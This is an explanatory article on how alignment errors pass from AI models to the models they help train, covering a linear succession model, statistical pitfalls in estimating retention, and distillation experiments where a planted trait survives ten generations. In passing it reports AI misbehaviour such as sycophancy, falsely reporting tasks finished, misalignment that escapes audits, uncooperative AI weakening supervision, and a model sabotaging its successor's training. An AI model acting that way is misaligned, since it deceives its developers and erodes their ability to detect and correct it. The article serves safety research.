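# Estimating how much alignment AI models pass on to their successors

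## What is alignment retention, and which quantities describe it?

Large language models learn to produce text from very large collections of examples. People once wrote nearly all of these examples, but earlier AI models now supply a growing share and also do much of the other work of building a new model. Quintin Pope, in a research agenda on AI systems that improve AI systems, thought the training data of OpenAI's GPT-4 probably contained text from its predecessor, GPT-3. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 the company's model, Claude, was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase.

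Alignment is the extent to which a model behaves as its developers intend. No current model is perfectly aligned; models sometimes help with requests they should refuse, flatter the user (sycophancy), or falsely report that a task is finished. A model that helps to make another may pass on such faults. Alignment retention is the degree to which behaviour, intended or not, carries over from one model to the next. It is not yet known whether retention will help developers or hinder them. Anthropic describes one future in which aligned models find better ways to align their successors, and another in which today's rare misbehaviour compounds from model to model, "growing more frequent but less understood".

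A lineage is a chain of models in which each helps produce the next, usually by generating its training data. Each step in the chain is a generation. A trait is any behavioural tendency that researchers can score, such as a refusal rate, sycophancy, or a preference they plant for an experiment. Alignment error, *e*, measures how often or how far a model departs from intended behaviour, with 0 meaning no departure. If a model should refuse 1,000 harmful requests but complies with 20, its error on that test is 0.02.

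### What passes from parent to successor

In distillation, a "teacher" model provides the training signal for a "student" model. The student is traditionally smaller, though Pope notes that the method also works when the teacher is no larger. The signal can be finished text or the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next word. In repeated distillation, each student becomes the teacher of the next. Each student starts from its own weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so only data passes from teacher to student.

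Self-training passes on the weights as well. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, studied a version in which one model plays both parts. As teacher it receives a prompt together with some extra context, such as a cue or a piece of feedback. As student it receives the prompt alone. Training shifts the weights a little, so that the student's predictions move towards the teacher's:

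θ(n+1) = θ(n) − η × (gradient of the mismatch)

Here θ is the model's weights and η is the step size. The updated model is both teacher and student in the next round. Whatever the update doesn't change carries over by default, whether good or bad. This isn't true of a distilled student that starts from scratch.

The link between successive releases of a commercial model is looser and harder to see. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among the training data, but its account of the training does not name those models. Later training aimed at the values in Claude's constitution, the company's written description of how Claude should behave. A release can therefore inherit data, a specification, and a training pipeline, including its code, filters and tests. EleutherAI's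 *dynamical models of ai governability* emphasises the pipeline, arguing that new pipelines take over a great deal from old ones through convention and existing tools. EleutherAI's own model assumes that a major release replaces half of the pipeline, measured by influence on behaviour.

It is not obvious which earlier model is the parent, and the choice can determine whether alignment went up or down. On Anthropic's automated audit, Mythos 5.1 showed slightly more misaligned behaviour overall than Claude Opus 5, but less than Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Sonnet 5.

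### A linear model of succession

The simplest description that fits all of these lineages is a straight line:

e(n+1) = R × e(n) + b + noise

The alignment error of generation *n* is e(n). The retention slope, *R*, is how much of a difference in alignment error between two parents reappears between their successors. If two teachers differ by 0.10 and their students, made in the same way, differ by 0.08, then R is 0.8. The new error, *b*, is the error that a generation would have even if its parent had none. Mislabelled data or a reward that reinforces the wrong behaviour can cause it. The noise is whatever would differ if somebody repeated the same generation, such as the random order of the training data. Some of the scatter in published scores comes from the test rather than the model, and successors don't inherit it, which complicates estimation.

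When R is between −1 and 1, a lineage has an equilibrium error level, which stays the same from one generation to the next apart from noise. Setting e(n+1) equal to e(n) gives this level as b/(1 − R). Each generation multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by R.

If R = 0.8 and b = 0.02, the equilibrium is 0.02/(1 − 0.8) = 0.10. A badly aligned lineage that starts at 0.30 falls to 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.02 = 0.26 in the first generation and to 0.228 in the second. A well-aligned lineage that starts at 0.02 gets worse, rising to 0.036 in the first generation.

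| Generation | Lineage from 0.30 | Lineage from 0.02 | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.020 | 0.280 |
| 1 | 0.260 | 0.036 | 0.224 |
| 2 | 0.228 | 0.049 | 0.179 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.074 | 0.092 |
| 10 | 0.121 | 0.091 | 0.030 |

Both approach 0.10, and the gap between them shrinks by a fifth each generation, so it halves in about three generations. With a slope of 0.99 and the same equilibrium, halving would take about 69 generations.

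Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, fitted the published model closest to this one. They had a language model rephrase, continue or take inspiration from a text, passed the result to another copy of the model, and repeated this for 50 steps. They scored the texts for toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length, then regressed the final score on the original text's score, with an intercept *I* and a slope *s*. The chain's "attractor" lies at I/(1 − s), which has the same form as b/(1 − R), and every combination of model, task and text property they tested had one. But they did not retrain the models between steps, so the slopes describe how texts drift and cannot stand in for R in a lineage of models. Each slope also covers all 50 steps. If every step followed the same line, a slope of 0.5 over the whole chain would correspond to about 0.986 per step.

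That conversion matters for models too. In the experiments of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, a single training step uses one prompt and one generated answer, while a distillation may use many thousands of such pairs. A slope of 0.98 per round becomes 0.82 over ten rounds. R is therefore close to meaningless unless we state what counts as one generation, and an R measured in self-training cannot simply replace a missing R for releases.

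A slope below 1 is also weaker reassurance than it looks. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) contains a continuous-time version of the same dynamics, in which alignment τ is a share between 0 and 1. With *T* for human verification effort and *D* for the rate of drift, it reads

dτ/dt = T − τ(T + D)

Alignment settles at T/(T + D) and error at D/(T + D), where T is the strength of verification and D is the strength of drift. An equilibrium error of 0.10 therefore requires verification nine times as strong as drift. If verification stops, alignment decays exponentially and error tends to 1. The slope of later error against starting error is below 1 over any stretch of time even then, because lineages with different starting errors all approach an error of 1 and the differences between them shrink.

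When R equals 1, inherited error never fades, and each generation adds b to it. When R is above 1, any difference in error between two parents is larger between their successors. With a positive b, error then climbs until it reaches the top of the scale, where the straight line no longer applies. With a negative b, the point b/(1 − R) can separate lineages that improve from lineages that worsen. Suppose a lineage follows e(n+1) = 1.2 × e(n) − 0.02 over some range of errors. (The negative intercept makes sense only as a local fit, since no model has an error below zero.) The balance point is again 0.10, but a lineage at 0.08 improves to 0.076 and one at 0.12 worsens to 0.124.

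### Why the retention ratio is not the slope

The retention ratio is the successor's score divided by the parent's. Computing it takes only one parent and one successor, but it mixes the slope with new error. Leaving noise aside, the ratio for alignment error is R + b/e(n). In the worked example, the first-generation ratio is 0.87 for the lineage that starts at 0.30 and 1.8 for the lineage that starts at 0.02. Someone who saw only one parent and successor would conclude that error fades in the first lineage or nearly doubles in the second, even though both follow the same process with a slope of 0.8. At equilibrium the ratio is exactly 1, whatever the slope.

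In one task of the telephone game, Perez and colleagues similarly found that Mistral-7B produced less toxic text than Llama3-8B after one step, but Llama3-8B's text was much less toxic after nine. Anyone who compared the models after only one step would have chosen the more toxic one for a long chain.

Researchers may prefer to score alignment itself, as a = 1 − e. The model then becomes

a(n+1) = R × a(n) + (1 − R − b)

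The intercept is different but the slope is still R. A high R therefore preserves a well-aligned parent's lead, but it also makes a badly aligned parent's errors last longer. The ratio, however, changes completely. When the second lineage's error rises from 0.02 to 0.036, its alignment falls from 0.98 to 0.964, so a summary could truthfully report that the successor retained 98 per cent of its parent's alignment even though its error was 80 per cent higher.

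That figure does not determine where the lineage will end, because different values of R and b can produce the same 98 per cent retention in the first step. With R = 0 and b = 0.036, the error then stays at 0.036. With R = 0.8 and b = 0.02, it rises to 0.10. With R = 1 and b = 0.016, it rises by 0.016 every generation and reaches total misalignment after about sixty generations.

### Baselines, audits and corrections

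Experiments on distillation often plant a harmless trait in a teacher and look for it in the student. Since the student may already have had some of the trait, the natural measure is the transfer ratio, which is the student's rise above its pre-distillation baseline divided by the teacher's distance above that baseline. Suppose a student names the owl as its favourite animal in 10 per cent of its answers before distillation and 35 per cent afterwards, with a teacher at 60 per cent. The transfer ratio is 25/50, or 0.5, and the retention ratio is 35/60, or 0.58. The transfer ratio equals R only if the relation is linear and a teacher at the baseline would leave the student there. If the training shifts the trait regardless of the teacher, the transfer ratio and R differ.

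All such scores depend on audit sensitivity, which is the share of a model's misbehaviour that a given audit detects. At a sensitivity of one half, a lineage that has settled at a true error of 0.10 appears to have settled at 0.05. The estimated slope is still correct if sensitivity is the same for every generation, because parents' and successors' scores shrink by the same factor. That condition is hard to meet. EleutherAI found in Anthropic's published model cards that newer audits tend to detect more misbehaviour in the same model, which suggests that the older audits missed some of it.

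Developer correction, *K*, is how strongly developers reduce the next model's error in response to the error they measured in the current one. With K = 0.3, they take 0.03 off the successor's error for every 0.10 they measure. An experimenter can run a distillation chain with K at zero, but a company that sells its models has strong reason to correct the errors it finds, so a slope across releases already includes the correction.

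A parameter is identifiable if no two of its values would produce the same observations. This is different from being precisely estimated. For example, if a lineage with no noise has always had an error of 0.10, then R = 0.8 with b = 0.02 and R = 0.5 with b = 0.05 both fit it perfectly. A thousand more generations at 0.10 would not distinguish them, but one generation of a second lineage, made in the same way from a worse starting model, would.

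### The basin of attraction hypothesis

Modest changes in these parameters can make the difference between a tolerable outcome and a bad one. EleutherAI models the AI labour that builds future AI as two self-reproducing pools, one cooperative with human oversight and one not. Its "leakage" rate, which corresponds to b, is the rate at which cooperative work accidentally produces uncooperative systems. Under the group's central estimates, the uncooperative pool settles at about 25 per cent of all AI labour. With half the estimated leakage, it settles just under 10 per cent, the level the group treats as the start of high risk, though it acknowledges that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary. In the linear model, halving b would only halve the uncooperative share, to 12.5 per cent. The larger fall presumably comes from feedback, since uncooperative labour in EleutherAI's model also weakens supervision.

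Some researchers hope that a sufficiently aligned model will make its successors more aligned than itself, so that a lineage that starts close enough to full alignment will move towards it unaided. They call this region of starting points a basin of attraction. Their hope requires more than R < 1. If R and b are constant, a successor improves on its parent only while the parent's error is above b/(1 − R), so progress stops at that level. For error to keep falling towards zero, b must also fall with each generation. A basin with an edge also requires the relationship between parent and successor error to be a curve, with a slope below 1 for well-aligned parents and above 1 somewhere further out. Nobody has located where the slope rises above 1.

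The case for the hypothesis is that an aligned model would use its abilities to make itself and its successors better aligned. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes a "Basin of Good Deference", made up of AIs that are aligned, wise and competent enough to ensure that the systems they build are even more so. The first of these AIs could be imperfect, because they would work on their own shortcomings. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues that no generation would have to solve the whole problem, since each would only have to align a slightly more capable successor. According to *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment*, the AI must be willing to revise its own goals, it must care about what humans want when it does so, and its repeated revisions must make net progress without leaving the basin. The essay acknowledges that meeting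 the last condition amounts to succeeding in a large and difficult research project. In its post, Redwood Research mostly sets aside the possibility that the first AIs are scheming against their developers. Even so, it is fairly confident only that something like the basin exists, and it leaves open how the basin works and how hard it is to get into.

In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal explore the Alignment Drift Hypothesis, which holds that after enough modifications an aligned system generally becomes misaligned, even if developers keep selecting for alignment with fixed and unreliable tests. The argument is that alignment is a specific configuration, so random changes mostly lead away from it, and selection removes only the misalignment that the tests detect while the rest accumulates. In the linear model, this means that b stays positive while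 audit sensitivity falls. But the three researchers also point out that misalignment that escapes every test is itself a specific configuration, so drift would need some reason to run in one direction, and they judge the hypothesis probably false for current AI agents. However, Abdel Sadek and colleagues did see safe models become steadily less safe over rounds of self-distillation. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that even AI agents doing honest alignment research could lead people to believe that a badly misaligned successor is safe.

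There is little direct evidence. *Is Friendly AI an Attractor?* describes a survey that asked 22 models from five companies how much they would want developers to give them more or less of each of 173 traits. The correlation between a model's answers and a rating of how aligned each trait is ranged from 0.04 for xAI's Grok 4.1 to 0.73 for OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini. The essay takes this spread as a sign that alignment is something companies train for rather than a state models would reach on their own. It also acknowledges that self-reports are a poor guide to behaviour. GPT-4o was somewhat opposed to becoming more sycophantic, yet it is the model users most often criticise for sycophancy. Even if every answer were sincere, the spread would not settle the question, because companies that train differently will have different values of b, and so different equilibria, even if R is well below 1 at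 all of them. The survey does include some successive releases: the correlation rose from 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.72 for Claude Opus 4.5, and fell from 0.27 for Grok 4 to 0.04 for Grok 4.1. But these pairs come from companies with different training methods, so we cannot use them to separate the slope from new error.

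## What can one series of scores reveal?

A longer record of a single lineage can separate the slope from new error, at least in principle. Suppose the generations are all of one kind, researchers score each with the same audit, and developers never act on the results. If the linear model holds exactly, without noise, three consecutive scores are enough. The first successor has an error of e1 = R × e0 + b, and the next has e2 = R × e1 + b. Subtracting one equation from the other removes b:

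R = (e2 − e1)/(e1 − e0)

In the worked example, the error of the lineage that started at 0.30 fell to 0.26 and then to 0.228. These drops are 0.04 and 0.032, so R is 0.032/0.04 = 0.8. Then b is 0.26 − 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.02, and the equilibrium is 0.10.

Small mistakes in the scores ruin this estimate. If the middle score comes out as 0.27 instead of 0.26, R appears to be 1.4 and b appears to be −0.15, which would mean that any lineage with an error above 0.375 gets steadily worse. If it comes out as 0.25, R appears to be 0.44 and the lineage seems to approach an equilibrium of 0.21. Mistakes of this size are normal, since an audit of 1,000 prompts on a model with a true error of 0.26 has a standard error of about 0.014. Reducing the standard error of R to 0.1 would take roughly 58,000 prompts per model, with a fresh sample each time, assuming no noise in the succession itself.

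The difficulty grows as the lineage approaches equilibrium. Each change in the error is 0.8 times the previous one, so by the tenth generation the change is only about 0.005. At equilibrium both differences are zero and the formula gives 0/0, which is why the lineage that had always been at 0.10 was equally consistent with R = 0.8 and R = 0.5.

Some kinds of noise help here. Suppose a bad batch of training data pushes one model's error from 0.10 to 0.15. With a slope of 0.8, its next two successors will have errors of 0.14 and 0.132, and this slow return reveals R. But if the model's true error never moved and the audit drew an unlucky set of prompts, the next score will drop straight back to about 0.10. Schuurman, Houtveen and Hamaker (2015), in *Incorporating measurement error in n = 1 psychological autoregressive modeling*, draw the same distinction in repeated measurements of one person's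 mood. They call disturbances that carry over "dynamic errors" and those that affect a single score "measurement errors". Dynamic errors make the slope identifiable even at equilibrium, while measurement errors distort the estimate of it.

### Noise in the parent's score

With more than three scores, an analyst can plot each successor's score against its parent's and fit a straight line by least squares. Statisticians call the underlying model a first-order autoregression, or AR(1). Every score except the first and last appears in the plot twice, once as a successor's and once as a parent's. Measurement noise in the successors' scores scatters the points up and down, which makes the slope less certain but doesn't tilt the line, while noise in the parents' scores spreads the points sideways, which flattens the line.

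The flattening happens because a parent with an unusually high score probably had some bad luck in the audit, and its successor doesn't inherit bad luck. The successor's score therefore tends to fall back even if every bit of the parent's true error survives. In a long series, the estimated slope is

R × (variance of true error)/(variance of true error + variance of noise)

If the noise variance is a quarter of the true variance, the fraction is 1/1.25, and a slope of 0.8 appears as 0.64. An ordinary audit could easily produce this much noise. Suppose the true error rates in a lineage vary around 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.02. At an error rate of 0.10, an audit of 900 prompts has a standard error of 0.01, so its noise variance is a quarter of the true variance.

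In daily mood ratings from eight women, Schuurman and colleagues found that measurement error made up about 30 to 50 per cent of the total variance. That much error would reduce the estimate of a true slope of 0.8 to between 0.56 and 0.40. The usual confidence intervals miss the true slope too often because they are calculated as if the scores were exact. In the researchers' simulations of 100 scores each, nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the true slope less than 90 per cent of the time once measurement error reached 13 per cent of the variance.

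### The bias of short series

The estimated slope would be wrong on average even if the scores were measured perfectly. A lineage with a high slope can easily spend eight generations on one side of its equilibrium. An analyst who fits a line to those scores will mistake the middle of that stretch for the equilibrium and random variation around it for correction. Even when successive generations are unrelated, the estimated slope is slightly negative on average, because if one score is above the series' average, others must be below it.

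Kendall, and Marriott and Pope, worked out the size of this bias in neighbouring papers in the journal *Biometrika* in 1954. Van Giersbergen (2004), in *On the Effect of Deterministic Terms on the Bias in Stable AR Models*, splits their result into two parts. For *n* transitions from parent to successor, the bias is approximately

−2R/n − (1 + R)/n = −(1 + 3R)/n

The −2R/n term would remain even if the analyst knew the intercept b, and the −(1 + R)/n term comes from having to estimate b. With R = 0.8 and eight transitions, the two terms add up to −3.4/8, or about −0.43, so the average estimate would be about 0.37, less than half the true slope. Individual estimates would also vary widely around that average, because the usual large-sample formula for the standard error, the square root of (1 − R²)/n, gives about 0.21.

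Both formulas are approximations for long series, so they are less accurate for only eight transitions. Solanas, Manolov and Sierra (2010), in *Lag-one autocorrelation in short series*, tested several estimators on 300,000 simulated series per condition. With ten scores and a true slope of 0.6, the average bias of least squares was −0.311, which matches the formula for nine transitions. But the estimates had a standard deviation of about 0.32, compared with 0.27 from the large-sample formula. With five scores, the bias was −0.63, compared with −0.70 from the formula. Van Giersbergen notes that the approximation also gets worse as R approaches 1. Mudelsee (2001), in *Note on the bias in the estimation of the serial correlation coefficient*, derived an additional term for series with a known mean. With this term, the calculated bias shrinks to zero near R = 1, where the simpler formula gives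 the largest bias. The figure of −0.43 therefore indicates the direction and rough size of the bias, but its second decimal place is unreliable.

A more elaborate model can increase the bias. An analyst who suspects that new error changes steadily as training methods improve might add a straight-line trend to the regression. Van Giersbergen shows that this doubles the part of the bias that comes from the intercept. In the example, the total bias would go from −0.43 to −0.65, and the average estimate would fall to 0.15. Phillips and Sul (2007) give a more extreme case in *Bias in dynamic panel estimation with fixed effects, incidental trends and cross section dependence*. They simulated 1,000 series of three transitions each, with a true slope of 0.9. After they removed a separate trend from each series, the fitted slope was −0.53.

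The starting point also matters, because the formulas assume that the first score is within the lineage's normal range around the equilibrium. Jarociński and Marcet (2014), in *Contrasting Bayesian and Frequentist Approaches to Autoregressions*, compared series that start this way with series whose starting points were spread 100 times as widely. With a true slope of 0.95 and 100 observations, the typical starts gave an average estimate of 0.91, while the widely spread starts left almost no bias. A long slide towards equilibrium shows the slope clearly because it is much larger than the noise. In the lineage that falls from 0.30 towards 0.10, suppose each generation adds random variation with a standard deviation of 0.01 and the audit is exact. Eight transitions then give a bias of only about −0.01 and a standard error of about 0.07. But an analyst who doesn't know the equilibrium can't be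 sure how far from it the lineage started.

Measurement noise and short series both make a lineage with a positive slope look more self-correcting than it is. At a slope of 0.37, inherited differences would halve in less than one generation rather than in about three. It is also hard to rule out that they never fade. A standard table quoted by Van Giersbergen implies that when the true slope is exactly 1, meaning no fading, one series in twenty still produces an estimate below about 0.86 after 100 transitions. Short series also make it hard to detect any inheritance. In simulations by Solanas and colleagues, the best tests distinguished a true slope of 0.6 from zero in about 30 per cent of series with ten scores and 67 per cent of series with twenty.

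### How the scoring scale changes the slope

Researchers don't have to measure alignment error as a simple failure rate. They could take the logarithm of that rate, since failure rates can differ by factors of a thousand. Or they could run each prompt twice and count only the cases in which the model misbehaves both times. If the runs are independent given the model's overall error *e*, this gives *e* squared. All three scales rank any set of models in the same order, but they can give different slopes.

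The table applies the three-score estimator to the two lineages from the worked example, again without noise.

| Score | Slope from 0.30, 0.26, 0.228 | Slope from 0.02, 0.036, 0.0488 | Slope at the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, *e* | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Logarithm of *e* | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Both of two runs fail, *e*² | 0.70 | 1.21 | 0.80 |

An analyst of the second lineage would conclude that differences in error grow from one generation to the next when measured on the squared scale, but halve when measured on the logarithmic scale. The arithmetic is correct in both cases. The results differ because a process that follows a straight line on one scale usually follows a curve on another, and the estimator measures the slope of whichever part of the curve the lineage is on.

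The right-hand column is the same throughout because of the chain rule. Let the new score be f(e), where f is smooth and invertible and has a slope of f′(e) that is never zero in the relevant range. A small change in the parent's new score corresponds to a change in its error that is smaller by a factor of f′(e(n)). The successor's error changes by R times as much, and its new score by f′(e(n+1)) times that. The slope on the new scale is therefore

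R × f′(e(n+1))/f′(e(n))

At an equilibrium, parent and successor have the same error, so the fraction equals 1 and only R remains. A claim that inherited differences fade near an equilibrium therefore means the same thing on every such scale. Away from equilibrium, a slope needs to be reported with its scale, and comparing slopes from studies that score different things is risky. Unfortunately, a lineage without noise provides no information about the slope at an equilibrium, which is where the slope is independent of the scale.

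The cancellation also fails if the scoring discards information, as when a judge places each model in one of a few categories. *Ordinal Outcome State-Space Models for Intensive Longitudinal Data* found that treating such categories as evenly spaced numbers could, in the worst conditions, produce an estimate roughly double the true slope of 0.3. This bias is in the opposite direction to the others, so an analyst can't assume that an estimate from coarse ratings is too low. Scores that pile up at zero may cause a related problem. *Skewness and Staging* reports that some researchers suspect a published link between the severity of psychiatric symptoms and their persistence is partly an artefact of healthy people scoring zero most of the time.

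### When the audit finds no failures

Serious failures may be so rare that every score is zero. The three-score estimator then gives 0/0 again, but the series still puts an upper bound on how common the failures are. Suppose one serious event, such as a model sabotaging the training of its successor, is enough to count a generation as failed, and ten generations have passed without one. If each generation independently had the same probability *p* of failing, the chance of ten generations without a failure would be (1 − *p*)^10. This equals 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.26, so the 95 per cent upper bound on *p* is about 26 per cent.

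A lineage with a serious problem could still produce ten clean generations in a row. If each generation had a 10 per cent chance of failure, this would happen 35 per cent of the time. Researchers would need 299 clean generations in a row to bring the 95 per cent upper bound on the chance of failure below 1 per cent.

Even the figure of 26 per cent depends on the generations being independent and equally likely to fail, and alignment retention gives a reason to doubt both. If successors inherit their parents' dispositions, the second clean generation partly repeats the evidence from the first. In the extreme case, where every model copies the status of the lineage's founder, ten clean generations amount to one observation, and the upper bound on the chance that a new lineage would fail is 95 per cent. If error is building up over the generations, the early ones were safer than the next one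 will be, so their clean record is weak evidence that the next one will be safe.

More prompts don't solve this. If each of the ten audits used 1,000 independent prompts and found no failures, the 10,000 clean responses would limit the average failure rate on such prompts to about 0.03 per cent. That helps judge the models already tested. But the eleventh model may differ from them because of something that happens once per generation, such as a change of training data, and the researchers have seen only ten generations.

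### Getting more out of existing data

If the old models are still available, the simplest remedy is to score them again with more prompts. In the earlier example, quadrupling the audit from 900 to 3,600 prompts cuts the noise variance from a quarter of the true variance to a sixteenth, and the apparent slope rises from 0.64 to 0.75. Another option is to score every model twice, with separate samples of prompts. Half the average squared difference between the two scores estimates the noise variance of a single score. If that is a fifth of the total variance, dividing the estimated slope of 0.64 by 0.8 recovers the true slope.

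Without repeated scores, an analyst can try to estimate the measurement noise from the series itself, since only dynamic errors carry over to later scores. Schuurman and colleagues found that this takes a lot of data. With 100 scores, the standard maximum-likelihood method estimated one of the two noise variances as zero in 10 to 55 per cent of simulated series, depending on the conditions, although both were usually present. With 500 scores, it still did so in almost 13 per cent. When R is zero, an analyst can't separate the two kinds of error this way, because dynamic errors then disappear after one generation, just as measurement errors do.

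Repeated scoring adds no transitions, so the short-series bias remains. Pooling several lineages adds transitions, but whether it removes the bias depends on the intercept. If all the lineages share the same b, perhaps because researchers used one recipe on different starting models, a large pool can estimate b accurately. Phillips and Sul note that the bias is negligible in large pools when the intercept is known. But lineages from different companies probably have different amounts of new error, and an analyst who gives each its own intercept has to estimate every one of them from a handful of scores. This leaves a bias however many lineages are pooled, which Nickell (1981) derived in *Biases in Dynamic Models with Fixed Effects*. For a slope of 0.8 and eight transitions per lineage, Phillips and Sul's version of the formula gives a bias of −0.27, so the estimate would be 0.53 even with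 unlimited lineages. With two transitions each, the bias would be −0.9 and the estimate slightly negative.

Assuming a shared intercept when there isn't one leads to the opposite mistake. If two companies' models inherit nothing and have constant errors of 0.05 and 0.15, a single line through the pooled data still has a slope of 1, because lasting differences between the companies look like inheritance. One compromise is to treat each lineage's parameters as draws from a common distribution. Krone, Albers and Timmerman (2016), in *Comparison of Estimation Procedures for Multilevel AR(1) Models*, tested this approach on simulated groups of series with 10 or 25 scores, and found less bias and more power than with separate parameters for each series. All of these methods are less reliable if something affects many lineages at once, such as a popular dataset that several companies adopt in the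 same year. Phillips and Sul show that with shared shocks the pooled estimate does not settle on a fixed value as the number of series grows.

An analyst can also correct for the short-series bias, since its size is roughly known. This works well in a large pool, where the estimate varies little. The analyst looks for the value of R that would produce a pooled estimate of 0.53 and finds 0.8. *Estimating Dynamic Panel Models* (Hausman and Pinkovskiy, 2017) proposes an estimator built on this idea, which calculates the bias as a function of the slope and solves for the slope.

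Correction works much less well for a single lineage. With eight transitions, the first-order formula gives an average estimate of 0.625 × R − 0.125. Reversing this turns 0.375 back into 0.8, but it also multiplies the standard error by 1.6, from 0.21 to 0.34. Two standard errors on either side gives a range of about 0.12 to 1.48, which covers everything from near-complete correction to rapid amplification. Sørbye, Nicolau and Rue (2020), in *Model-based bias correction for short AR(1) and AR(2) processes*, consider such linear corrections too inaccurate for short series. They instead simulated thousands of series for each of 191 true slopes and fitted a curve to correct estimates from series of 10 to 50 scores. With 15 scores, their correction reduced the average bias from −0.080 to −0.0015. (The averages are small partly because they include negative slopes, whose bias often has the opposite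 sign.) But the variance rose from 0.055 to 0.084, and the typical overall error rose from 0.263 to 0.286. At that length, their method moves any estimate above 0.5 to nearly 1, so a lineage that appears to lose almost half of its inherited error each generation could well be losing almost none. Dou, Ariens and colleagues, in *Reexamining an old story*, argue that without more information, reducing bias always increases variance.

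The additional information can come from a prior, a probability distribution that describes how plausible each parameter value was before anyone saw the scores. Analysts should publish their priors, since in short series the prior visibly affects the estimate. Krone, Albers and Timmerman (2015), in *A comparative simulation study of AR(1) estimators in short time series*, simulated series of ten scores with a true slope of 0.5. A flat prior, which treats all slopes between −1 and 1 as equally plausible, gave an average estimate of 0.38. A "reference" prior, which puts more weight near −1 and 1, gave 0.46, and this rose to 0.53 when the researchers also made their prior for the average level of the series less specific. They judged every method they tried poor at this length, with or without a prior.

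A flat prior doesn't remove the bias by itself. Jarociński and Marcet consider an analyst with a flat prior and a least-squares estimate of 0.95 from 100 observations. If the analyst treats the first score as unrelated to the equilibrium, the best estimate stays at 0.95. If the analyst assumes that the series started in its normal range, the best estimate rises to about 0.97. Anyone who studies a lineage of models must make the same choice, and should say whether the first model was typical of the lineage or an outlier.

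The prior can matter even more when a series contains no failures. After ten generations without a failure, someone who started with a flat prior on the failure probability should put the chance that the eleventh fails at 1 in 12. Someone who started with an estimate of 1 in 100, held as confidently as if it were based on about 100 earlier observations, should put it at 1 in 110.

Off-the-shelf methods can also contain a strong hidden assumption. Neither prior on the slope in the 2015 simulations gives any probability to values above 1, and the correction by Sørbye and colleagues never returns such a value. That is reasonable for moods or animal populations that stay within a stable range. But an analyst who applies these methods to a lineage of AI models assumes that inherited misalignment doesn't grow, which may be what the analysis was supposed to find out. A prior for that purpose has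 to give some probability to values above 1, and data from only a few generations will leave much of that probability in place.

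## How much of a trait survives repeated distillation?

Distillation experiments avoid several of these problems. Researchers can plant a trait that the base model lacks, use the same recipe at every generation and leave the results uncorrected. They can also run a control lineage without the planted trait. The most controlled chain so far uses training data with no visible connection to the trait.

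### Subliminal learning

A student model can pick up a trait from data that never mentions it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) prompted a language model to love owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything else, then trained a second copy of the same model on the rest. This student named the owl as its favourite animal much more often than the original model or a student trained on numbers from a model without the owl prompt.

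The researchers call this subliminal learning. They also found it with other animals, trees and misalignment, and when the teacher produced code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers. In the 2026 *Nature* version, the filter removed 23 to 38 per cent of the number data, and every student trained on 10,000 of the remaining examples.

The effect usually requires the teacher and student to share a base model, meaning the same weights before either received the training or prompt under study. Training on numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano changed a student based on GPT-4.1 nano but not one based on Qwen2.5. Cloud and colleagues helped explain this by proving that if the two models start from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's outputs can't move the student away from the teacher. Roughly, whatever makes the teacher like owls also slightly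 changes the numbers it writes, and a student with the same starting weights moves in the same direction when it learns to reproduce them. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found some transfer between different base models, though it was generally much weaker.

### A chain of ten generations

In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) repeated the distillation step ten times, starting with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with about seven billion weights. They made a teacher by training a copy of it on 90 questions and answers, in which every answer named owls. The teacher then continued 30,000 lists of random numbers. A filter kept only the continuations made up of digits, spaces and simple punctuation, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of Qwen2.5 on all of those. That student generated the numbers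 for the next student, and so on to generation ten, with no student trained on text about owls.

The researchers ran three such lineages, each from a separately trained teacher. They gave every model 20 prompts that asked it to choose an animal, collected three answers to each, and used a keyword screen to count the answers that mentioned an owl. A human annotator checked 340 of the answers and agreed with the screen on all of them.

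All three teachers mentioned owls in every answer. Across the three lineages, 100 of 180 answers (55.6 per cent) mentioned owls at generation one and 38 of 180 (21.1 per cent) at generation ten. The final rates for each lineage were 20, 18 and 25 per cent. The base model mentioned an owl in none of 300 answers, so the remaining 21 per cent isn't background. Because the baseline is zero, the retention ratio and the transfer ratio are equal, at 0.556 for the first step.

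Vo and colleagues also studied the models' activations, the numbers that each layer computes when a language model reads a prompt. They used the average difference between each teacher's activations and the base model's to find the direction in which owl training had moved the teacher. Their activation probe measures how far a student has moved from the base model in that direction. They scored each lineage using the teachers of the other two, so that no lineage helped to define the direction it was scored on. At layer 24 of 28, the students had 71 to 80 per cent of their teacher's score after one generation and still had 56 to 58 per cent after ten.

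As a control, the researchers ran a lineage for two generations with an untouched copy of the base model as the first parent. Its probe scores stayed close to zero. Another lineage began with an owl-loving teacher that mostly answered the number task in words, so only 444 of its 30,000 answers passed the filter. The researchers call this lineage "extinguished" because the trait never took hold in the students.

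### Fitting the decay

The loss per generation is better estimated from generation one than from the original teacher, because the teacher learned its preference from text about owls and all later parents learned theirs from numbers. The rate fell from 55.6 per cent at generation one to 21.1 per cent at generation ten. If the lineages lost the same proportion of the trait at each of those nine steps, each generation would keep 0.90 of its parent's rate (the ninth root of 0.211/0.556), and the trait would halve in between six and seven generations. Starting from the teacher gives a factor of 0.86 (the tenth root of 0.211), which predicts a rate of 86 per cent at generation one, about 30 points too high.

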